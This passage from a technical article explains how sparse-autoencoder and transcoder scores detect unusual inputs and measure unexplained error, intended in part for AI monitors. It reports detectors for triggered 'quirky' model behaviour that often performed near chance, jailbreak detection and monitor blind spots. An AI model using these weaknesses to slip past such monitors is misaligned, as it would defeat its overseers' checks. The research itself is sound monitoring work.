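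An SAE is only worth using here if its scores beat simpler ones. One simpler score is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average training activation, giving more weight to deviations in directions where activations normally vary little. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating clean stories from misspelled ones on the small model.

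| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Energy did best, though its lead over the Mahalanobis distance is modest given that the Mahalanobis distance needs no SAE. Suresh and colleagues emphasise that energy measures something different from the other scores, since at 20% typos its correlation was 0.09 with entropy and −0.07 with the Mahalanobis distance. But at 80% typos these correlations rose to 0.43 and 0.66. The scores seem to differ mostly when there are few typos and ordinary variation between stories matters more.

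Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelled stories into ten groups by energy and fine-tuned a separate copy of the small model on each group. Training on the highest-energy groups led to a final loss about 3% lower than training on the lowest-energy group. Sorting by Mahalanobis distance instead gave a 1.6% improvement for the highest-scoring groups, and sorting by entropy gave almost none. The model evidently learned more about typos from high-energy stories, as we would expect if energy tracks how unfamiliar a story is to the model.

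### Thresholds for the energy score

Suresh and colleagues first describe a z-score method for turning the score into a decision. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the energy on training data, then flags a new input if its energy is more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean. The results below are for the small model with typos in 80% of words.

| Threshold above the mean | Clean stories accepted | Misspelled stories flagged | Overall accuracy |
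|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 85.2% | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| 2 standard deviations | 97.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.8% | 88.6% | 94.2% |

The share of clean stories accepted is close to what a normal distribution predicts, so someone could set the false alarm rate in advance without any examples of unusual text. The share of unusual text caught is less predictable. Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the kind and severity of the shift, and text with 80% typos is easy to detect. The overall accuracy gives clean and misspelled stories equal weight, whereas a deployed model might receive one unusual input in a thousand. A threshold of two standard deviations would then produce about 23 false alarms for every correct one.

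Decisions from different layers mostly agreed in this test, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.87 and 0.98 for every pair of layers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement might be weaker on subtler shifts, where each layer's score separates the two groups less well.

The second method is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around ordinary examples and flags whatever falls outside. Suresh and colleagues used it to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 9,938 prompts written to make a model break its rules, and an automated grader judged that 4,571 had succeeded. Successful jailbreaks activated more features on the last token of the prompt. Using only the number of extra features, the classifier correctly classified 68.0% of the failed jailbreaks and 67.4% of the successful ones. This is a harder problem than spotting typos, since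 every prompt was adversarial, and the result is too weak to act on alone.

### Which features are active

Even with a TopK SAE, *which* features are active can reveal that an input is unusual. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) counted the features that were active on a test prompt but not on any prompt in a trusted set.

They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" one. The trusted prompts were easy questions with Alice-like names. The test prompts were harder questions with names from both groups that the detector had not seen. A good detector would flag the prompts that switched the model to the faulty rule.

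On Llama 3.1 8B, the count of new features had a mean AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. A method that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set reached 0.762, also without an SAE. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the new-feature count and the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99. The two methods therefore tended to do well on the same tasks, but this doesn't show whether they flagged the same prompts.

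Results varied widely between tasks around this average. Counting new features worked almost perfectly on addition, with an AUROC of 0.998. On judging city populations and the sentiment of texts, the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried averaged 0.494 and 0.528, which is close to guessing, even though Llama had learned the faulty rules for those tasks too. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the project, called its results "discouraging" in an update, because a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it.

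On many questions the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. The count of new features did no worse on these questions (AUROC 0.747) than on those where the faulty and correct rules disagree (0.715). So the count tracked the context that triggers the faulty rule, or the rule itself, rather than whether the answer was wrong.

### SAE detectors for image models

Much of the work on using SAEs to detect unusual inputs concerns image classifiers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train TopK SAEs at several layers of a classifier and store the average feature activations for each class. For a new image, the method computes the cosine similarity at each layer between the image's feature activations and the average for its predicted class. It flags the image if the mean similarity across layers is too low.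 The score does not use the reconstruction error or the feature count.

The normal images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unusual images came from eight datasets of other subjects, including handwritten digits, textures and medical images, and from three altered versions of ImageNet. On a vision transformer, the method had an average AUROC of 0.924 on the eight datasets, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven existing detectors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, it wrongly accepted 26.4% of unusual images as normal, compared with 33.9% for the best existing detector. On ResNet-50, an older kind of network, it performed about as well as the best existing detector.

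The improvement on the vision transformer came largely from images that look nothing like ImageNet. On NINCO and SSB-Hard, two datasets chosen to be difficult, the method was no more than 0.001 ahead of the best alternative.

Karmacharya and colleagues also checked whether the features described the images correctly, which bears more directly on misfit. They had GPT-5.5 label the features and then judge whether the labels of an image's most active features fitted the image. The labels fitted normal images more often than unusual ones, and the gap was wider in later layers, so unusual input made the feature description less accurate, at least in this setting. However, GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged the labels, so its mistakes could affect both steps.

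Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, use the relative strengths of the features. They found that an unusual image tends to activate the main features of whichever class it resembles, but more weakly and more evenly than a real member of the class. Their score takes the class's main features, scales the strengths to sum to 1, and measures the divergence from the class's average profile. If that profile is $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and an image gives $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, the score is

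$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.6} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.1} = 0.17$$

A score of 0 would be a perfect match. The same three features are active in both profiles, so counting active features would not distinguish them. On a vision transformer, the method wrongly accepted 41.0% of unusual images, the lowest share of the 13 methods compared. Its AUROC of 0.873 was second to an existing detector's 0.876.

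Oh and colleagues chose TopK because, they argue, an L1-trained SAE may respond to an unfamiliar image with many weak activations, which would blur the profile. Suresh and colleagues avoided TopK because they count active features, and those weak activations are the signal they need. The choice of SAE therefore has to depend on the score, and someone who already has a TopK SAE should use the identity or relative strength of its features rather than their number.

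Neither image method works directly for text generation, because both compare an input with the average of its predicted class, and a language model generating open-ended text has no short list of classes.

### When the model knows a text and the SAE does not

All these scores measure what is unusual for the SAE. Suresh and colleagues treat this as a sign of what is unusual for the model, assuming that the SAE approximates the model's representations well. Their main experiment could not test this assumption because the small GPT-2 and its SAEs were trained on the same stories, so a typo was new to both.

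When an SAE is trained on narrower text than the model, an input can be unlike the SAE's training data but not the model's. This was true of Russian text for the Qwen SAE of Koriagin and colleagues. It is also true of refusals, which are routine for a chat model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on web text could not reconstruct the refusal direction of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat from a few interpretable features.

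A high reconstruction error on Russian text therefore correctly indicates a problem with the features, but it would be a mistake to infer that the model handles Russian poorly.

Conversely, an input that is strange to the model can get normal scores from the SAE. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulSAE* that SAEs trained on text the model can't handle well learn "fake features" that misrepresent the model. They count a feature as fake if it is active on more than 10% of randomly generated tokens. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on text the model had generated from an empty prompt had a lower share of fake features than SAEs trained on web text. An SAE that learns features for nonsense may reconstruct nonsense with low error. The energy score would also be low if nonsense was common enough in the SAE's training data to make those features common.

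Calculating $s$ and the rates $p_i$ on text from the intended use, instead of the SAE's training data, would remove some false alarms. A feature for Cyrillic letters is rare on English web pages but common for a service with Russian users, so its weight in the energy score would fall. But the new median would also make a typical error on that text look normal, even if the dictionary lacks features for much of what the model represents there. Anyone who does this should therefore keep the unadjusted error as well.

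## Replacing the activation with its reconstruction and checking the output

Single-pass scores ignore the model's output, so they cannot show whether the part of an activation that the SAE lost mattered. A substitution test checks this by running the model on the reconstruction:

1. Run the model on a text as usual. Record its next-token probabilities and the activation of every token at the chosen layer.
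2. Encode each activation into feature activations.
3. Decode the feature activations into a reconstruction.
4. Put the reconstruction in place of the activation and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the new next-token probabilities with the original ones.

In the three-number example, replacing $(3, 4, 1)$ with its reconstruction $(3, 4, 0)$ changes the model's output from 4 to 3. Adding back the leftover vector $(0, 0, 1)$ would restore the output to exactly 4, which is why circuit graphs include it as an error node.

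If the output changes, the features alone don't account for what the model did. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that they do, because errors can cancel. If the SAE returned $(2, 4, 2)$, both coordinates that matter would be wrong, but the output would still be 4.

The result also depends on how many activations the tester replaces. Activations at later tokens depend on those at earlier tokens, so errors can build up when the tester replaces every activation in a text. Replacing a single activation isolates one token's error but leaves the model with the original activations everywhere else.

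### Top-token agreement, KL divergence and loss gap

There are several ways to compare the next-token probabilities of the two runs. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies SAEs to a model of patients' disease histories, uses two common measures. Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which the most probable token stays the same. The KL divergence compares all the probabilities. If $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ the one computed from the reconstruction, then

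$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The loss gap is the model's loss with the reconstruction minus its original loss, where the loss is the negative log probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Suppose the original probabilities of tokens A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes them to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The top token changes from A to B, and the KL divergence is 0.09 with natural logarithms. The loss gap depends on which of the three tokens comes next.

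| Actual next token | Original probability | Probability with reconstruction | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.41 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.51 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If C comes next, the gap is zero even though the model now prefers a different token. If B comes next, the reconstruction seems to have improved the model. The average of the three gaps, weighted by the original probabilities, is 0.09, which is the KL divergence. The KL divergence is therefore the loss gap we would expect if the model's original probabilities were right, and we can calculate it without knowing the actual next token.

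Negative gaps also occur in real models. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap of −0.20 on Llama 3.2 1B, compared with +0.10 for a standard TopK SAE with the same number of active features. The paper attributes the negative gap to its SAE removing parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. The method also uses the actual next token to choose which layer to replace, so the choice may carry some information about the answer. In either case, the reconstruction changed the model's behaviour but would score better than a perfect reconstruction on the signed loss gap. The absolute gap and the KL divergence avoid this problem.

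Published results often rescale the loss. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, defines the share of loss recovered as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original loss, $H^*$ the loss with reconstructions and $H_0$ the loss with every activation set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer usually wrecks the model, so the score tends to look good. If the three losses are 3, 3.5 and 12, the share recovered is 94%, although the loss rose by a sixth. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a KL score with the same zero baseline. Gao and colleagues reported 98.2% loss recovered for their SAE with 16 million features, but they considered it more natural to ask how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss.

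### A score for a single output

These averages describe an SAE's overall performance, but a monitor has to score individual outputs. It can use the KL divergence, which doesn't require a correct answer. After the model has written its answer, the monitor runs the prompt and answer through the model again with reconstructions in place and computes the KL divergence at each token of the answer. This adds the computation of running the SAE and repeating the layers after it. The mean over tokens can summarise the result, but it could hide a large change at one decisive token, such as "not", so the maximum is also worth recording.

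Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, give two examples on Llama 3 8B. In one, the premises imply that a violinist is not completely silent on stage, and the model correctly predicts "silent" to complete the conclusion. It makes the same prediction with the reconstruction at layer 24, and the KL divergence is 0.01. In the other, the correct conclusion is that an enzyme is not insoluble. The original model predicts the first piece of "insoluble", but with the reconstruction it predicts "a", and the KL divergence is 1.47.

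The model answered both prompts correctly, but the features accounted for only one of the answers. The result also depends on the layer. When reconstructions replaced the activations at layer 12, the model predicted an exclamation mark for both prompts, with KL divergences of 8.12 and 7.61.

### Are reconstruction errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee called SAE errors in GPT-2 small "pathological" because replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the output much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the model relies on.

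However, comparing the SAE's error with an error in a random direction may make the SAE look worse than it should. Activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, while random errors spread evenly over all of them. In the three-number example, the SAE's error has length 1 and changes the output by 1. A random error of length 1 changes it by 0.71 on average, so the SAE's error looks unusually harmful. But suppose activations differ from text to text only in their first and third coordinates. A random error of length 1 within those two coordinates changes the output by 0.90 on average, which shrinks the gap between the SAE's error and a random one from 0.29 to 0.10.

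Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested more realistic directions, though not SAE errors. They found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a randomly generated one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found this comparison flawed because moving towards another activation also subtracts part of the original one, which itself has a large effect. They instead moved the activation along the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or random ones with the same covariance as real activations.

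Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment on about 2 million tokens. The reconstructions still did much more damage than evenly spread random errors, but generally about as much as the new baselines. The damage was nearly the same at layer 6, but other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain this variation.

On average, an SAE's error is therefore about as harmful as an ordinary difference of the same length between two activations. This is less alarming than Gurnee's result, but such differences can still change an output. To see whether the error is unusually harmful or just large for a single output, a monitor could divide the KL divergence it causes by the average KL divergence from realistic random errors of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim mostly report averages over tokens, so it is unclear how stable this ratio would be for a single output.

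Small reconstruction errors may have no visible effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel found that a real activation sits on a plateau, where small changes in a random direction barely affect the output. In their example, the output hardly changed until the activation had been rotated by about 40 degrees. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found plateaus around SAE reconstructions, with a small systematic shift in where the output starts to change quickly. A substitution test can therefore miss gaps in the features if the resulting error is too small to push the activation off its plateau.

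### Why a failed test need not mean missing features

Part of the loss gap comes from how researchers train SAEs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and then added the KL divergence to the loss for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the loss gap by 20% to 50%. Small trainable corrections to the language model or to the SAE's output also helped, but combining the methods helped little more. Karvonen concludes that the methods all remove the same easily corrected error.

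Keeping massive activations out of the SAE also helps. When Delisle and Tan did this, the damage that reconstructions did to the model fell by up to 44% at the same number of active features. A monitor would work better with an SAE that has both corrections, because a high score would then be more likely to mean that the dictionary is missing something.

Passing the test doesn't show that the features are the right ones. Braun and colleagues warned that a model can reach a similar output by a different internal route. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while keeping either the feature directions or the encoder at or near random starting values. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones, and scored about as well on tests of interpretability and of editing facts. An SAE could therefore preserve much of the activation, and presumably much of the output,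 with directions that training barely changed.

The result still depends on which features are active. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the strengths of the active features but randomly reassigned them to other features, the loss gap rose sharply in all three models they tested. They point out that the same would happen with a dictionary of learned but meaningless directions.

### A certificate for average loss

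Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal turn the substitution test into a guarantee about a model's average loss on new text. They first run the model on a calibration sample and collect every feature that is ever among the 64 strongest. This set is the feature pool. They then build a proxy, which is the original model running on reconstructions that use only features from the pool. If $R$ is the expected loss in bits per token and $M$ is the original model, then

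$$R(M) \le R(\text{proxy}) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average absolute loss gap between the original model and the same model on unrestricted reconstructions. The support mismatch $\eta$ is the probability that a new input has at least one of its 64 strongest features outside the pool. $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. To keep it finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's probabilities equally with a uniform distribution, so no token has zero probability. For Llama 3 8B, $\Delta$ is about 17 bits.

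The proof starts from a premise that the original model's expected loss exceeds its expected loss on unrestricted reconstructions by at most $\epsilon$. When the pool contains all the features an input needs, restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing. For the remaining share $\eta$ of inputs, the restriction changes the loss by at most $\Delta$, which adds at most $\Delta\eta$ on average.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate these expected values from $N$ held-out sequences and add a margin for sampling error. They calculate the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the sample average of a bounded quantity is likely to be from its true average. The margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

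For Llama 3 8B with the SAE at layer 30, the three terms sum to $6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 = 7.170$ bits. With 10,000 sequences, the margin adds 0.75 bits, so the model's expected loss is at most 7.92 bits with 95% confidence. The table compares the three models, with losses in bits per token.

| Model and layer | Original loss | Proxy loss | Certified upper limit | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
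| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 30 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 17.0 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of guessing uniformly among all tokens. A stricter certificate, which covers every possible pool of the same size at once, became non-vacuous after about 2,000 sequences for GPT-2 small, 3,000 for Gemma-2B and 5,000 for Llama.

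The standard is very lenient. The proxy's loss includes most of the damage from reconstruction, and the bound adds the loss gap again, so it is roughly the original loss plus twice the gap. For Llama, the reconstructions could add almost 6 bits per token and still receive a certificate, given enough data and no mismatch. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a bound calculated directly from the original model's loss on the same sequences would be much tighter, at 5.5 bits. Using the SAE to calculate the bound is useful mainly for showing how much damage the reconstructions do.

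That damage varies greatly between layers of Llama. The certificate limit in the table is the lowest value the certificate could reach with unlimited data. HellaSwag is a test with four choices per question, and the original model scores 63.4% on it.

| Layer | Loss gap (bits) | Same top token | Certificate limit (bits) | HellaSwag accuracy of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4 | 0.8% | 26.3 | 27.3% |
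| 12 | 6.8 | 14.7% | 19.3 | 30.6% |
| 16 | 5.4 | 18.1% | 17.05 | 40.3% |
| 20 | 3.5 | 36.2% | 12.5 | 44.1% |
| 24 | 2.6 | 46.6% | 10.7 | 54.1% |
| 30 | 0.9 | 67.0% | 7.2 | 58.2% |

Layer 20 can get a certificate even though the reconstruction changes the top token almost two-thirds of the time. No amount of data would be enough to certify layer 16 or the earlier layers tested, since uniform guessing has a loss of 16.97 bits.

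To find out why early layers do worse, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and reconstructed runs after each subsequent layer. Errors introduced at early layers were noticeable from the start and grew sharply within one or two layers, while those introduced at late layers started small and barely grew. This pattern isn't general, since the differences between layers were much weaker in GPT-2 small.

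The test set-up probably exaggerates the damage in Llama. Llama's SAEs were trained to use 192 features at a time, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64 so that all three models had the same limit. With 128 features at layer 30, the stricter certificate needed about 1,000 sequences instead of 5,000.

The guarantee covers average loss on text from the same source as the samples, here 32-token sequences of English web text. It doesn't cover individual outputs. An average gap of 0.85 bits could mean that every output changed slightly, or that one in twenty changed by 17 bits and the rest not at all. The certificates remained non-vacuous when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, but not when the text was entirely random. Even so, a certificate from web pages doesn't cover other kinds of text, such as medical conversations.

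### Sparse Semantic Dimension

Earlier in 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, had derived a similar bound for a different purpose. They wanted to explain why language models with enormous numbers of parameters still do well on new text. They proposed measuring a model's complexity by the features it uses. For a pool of $P$ features from a dictionary of $m$, the sparse semantic dimension is

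$$\text{SSD} = P \ln\frac{em}{P}$$

This is an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of possible pools of size $P$. The bound has the same three terms as the later certificate, plus a penalty that grows with $\sqrt{\text{SSD}/N}$.

The formula is a poor approximation when the pool contains nearly the whole dictionary, as it did here. For 24,510 of GPT-2 small's 24,576 features, it gives about 24,576, while the exact logarithm is 454. The later paper uses the exact logarithm in its stricter certificate, which is the main reason the certificate needs much less data. The SSD bound became non-vacuous only after about 55,000 sequences for GPT-2 small and 28,000 for Gemma-2B.

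### Using parts of the certificate to flag single inputs

The loss gap and the support mismatch are averages, but each can also be computed for a single input, so both could serve as misfit scores. For generated text, the loss gap would use the tokens the model wrote, since there is no other text to compare with.

The loss gap can miss differences between the model and its proxy when both predict badly. For Gemma-2B, the gap was 0.50 bits on English text and 0.14 on random tokens. For GPT-2 small, it fell from 0.22 to 0.06, which would also suggest that the features work better on random tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal attribute the smaller gaps to the model and its proxy both collapsing to uniform guessing, but another cause seems more likely for Gemma. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 17.97 bits, whereas the proxy's loss was 18.78, close to the maximum of 18.97 that mixing with a uniform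 distribution allows. Both versions probably gave the actual tokens almost no probability before mixing, and the maximum hid any difference between them. A KL divergence between the unmixed distributions would not have this limit.

A monitor could also flag any input that needs features outside the pool. The flag rate depends heavily on the amount of calibration text. For Llama at layer 30, the share of ordinary web text flagged fell from 24.7% with 280,000 calibration tokens to 0.3% with 2.24 million, while the loss gap stayed almost the same. The larger pool contained 99.7% of the dictionary, which left few features to trigger a flag. A pool collected from a narrower intended use, such as tax questions, might be more informative.

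Even on random tokens, the size of the mismatch term implies that only about 9% of inputs for Gemma-2B and 12% for GPT-2 small needed a feature outside the pool. Like the count of new features that Johnston and colleagues used, this score detects unfamiliar features, but it misses content that has no feature in the dictionary.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose the active feature count as a warning sign, without the limit of 64. The table gives the average count for three kinds of text.

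| Text | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| English web text | 52.0 | 60.3 |
| Computer code | 60.0 | 64.3 |
| Random tokens | 78.9 | 78.3 |

One proposal is to flag inputs with more than 500 active features, because the highest count for Gemma-2B was 3,840 on random tokens but only 237 on English. However, the random-token counts had a mean of 78.3 and a standard deviation of 93.7, so at most 5% of those inputs can exceed 500, and the rule would miss at least 95% of them. It would flag nothing for GPT-2 small, where the highest count was 419. A lower threshold would catch more random text but would not separate code from English, because their average counts differ by less than half a standard deviation in both models.

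## Tracing how much of one output passes through unexplained error

A substitution test measures how much damage a reconstruction does, but it doesn't show how the lost part of an activation affected the output. Error tracing keeps that part in the calculation and follows its influence through the layers. The best-known version is Anthropic's circuit tracing, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method produces a graph of what led to one output on one prompt, including the parts that no feature explains.

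### Transcoders and the replacement model

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. An SAE describes the activations before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP computes its output from its input. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a few active features at a time. Its features can replace the MLP's neurons.

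A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

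Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

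The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of every MLP. Running it is a demanding substitution test because errors build up across layers. The best replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. To avoid "boring" tokens, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Confident predictions are probably easier to preserve, so the match rate on ordinary text may be higher. The 50% figure does not cover outputs that the original model got wrong.

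### Error nodes make the outputs match

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model. For every token and layer, they add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on the others, and the denominators of the model's normalisation steps. For that prompt, the result gives exactly the same output as the original model.

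This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always returned zero would match too, because the added errors would contain every MLP's entire output. Even a good transcoder may compute the right values differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. They therefore also perturb features to check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

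When attention and normalisation are frozen, the input to each feature (before its activation threshold) is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. If a source feature has strength $a_s$ and its weight on a target is $w_{s \to t}$, the edge is $a_s w_{s \to t}$. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and the error nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can show what an error affected but not what caused it.

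### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores summarise how much of a graph the features account for. Both begin by taking the absolute value of every edge and dividing each node's incoming edges by their total. The result is a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's strength, and adding up all paths gives the influence matrix:

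$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Let $u_s$ be the influence of node $s$ on the output, with $u = 1$ for the output itself. (With several likely output tokens, the calculation weights them by probability.) The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes:

$$\text{Replacement} = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} u_s}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} u_s + \sum_{\text{errors}} u_s}$$

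The completeness score, as *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it, takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors and averages these shares, weighted by the node's influence:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_t u_t \left(1 - \sum_{e \in \text{errors}} A_{te}\right)}{\sum_t u_t}$$

The sums over $t$ cover the features and the output. The example graph has one token, two features F and G, one error node and one output. The table gives the share of each node's input that comes from each source.

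| Node | From token | From F | From G | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.0 | – | – | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0.6 | – | 0.4 |
| Output | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

G's influence on the output is 0.5. F acts both directly and through G, so its influence is $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. The error node's influence is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. The token acts only through F and has an influence of 0.6. The scores are

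$$\text{Replacement} = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4} = 0.60, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.6} = 0.81$$

Errors supply 20% of the output's direct input, but 40% of the influence on it once we include what reaches it through G. Completeness is higher than replacement because it partly counts paths that features mostly explain. The gap widens on longer paths. In a chain of ten nodes that each get 10% of their input from errors, completeness is 0.90, but replacement is $0.9^{10} = 0.35$.

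The scores use the absolute values of edges, so they don't measure how much the output would change without the errors. In the earlier three-number example, the features contributed 3 to an output of 4 and the error contributed 1, which gives a replacement score of 0.75. If two error nodes contributed +2 and −1 instead, the output and the net error would be the same, but the errors would account for 3 of 6 units of absolute influence and the score would fall to 0.50.

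### What moves the scores

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for cross-layer transcoders, reports approximate scores for two small public models.

| Model | Dictionary | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, one prompt | Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.61 | 0.80 |
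| 18-layer model, same prompt | Per-layer, 10 million features | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The first two rows can be compared with each other but not with the third, which comes from different models and prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found that, across 260 evaluation prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped most. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

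Shorter paths probably explain much of the cross-layer advantage. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features that the cross-layer transcoder merged into its first layer. However, some of those features also activated a "Denmark" feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the original model also works that way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful than the per-layer graph despite its better score.

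Pruning also changes the scores. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers remove the least influential nodes and count them as error. On one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, even though the features had not changed.

A high replacement score doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the explanation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of the MLPs' own neurons has a score of 1.0. This graph has no error because nothing has been replaced, but features were meant to be easier to understand than neurons.

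The replacement score can also disagree with a substitution test. In a joint report by researchers from five organisations who replicated circuit tracing, Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues describe fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 on the model's output, following Karvonen. This brought the replacement model's output closer to the original's, lowering the KL divergence between them from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so training had not reduced the influence of the error nodes.

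A monitor could use one minus the replacement score as a misfit score for a single output. It would need to compare conversations of similar length, because *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that the replacement score rose with length across 300 held-out conversations of two, four or six turns. A fixed threshold would therefore flag short conversations more often, even if the features described them equally well.

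Computing time is another obstacle because it grows with the number of active features. A 200-token prompt with 88 active features per token has about 17,600 in total. Researchers often cap the number. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, kept only the 4,096 most influential features for each prompt.

### When errors carry the behaviour

Error nodes sometimes hide the part of the computation that matters most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with misspellings and random capitals, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its answer, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show what had triggered the refusal. In another part of the joint replication report, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write that there are often too many error nodes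 to trace the important circuits.

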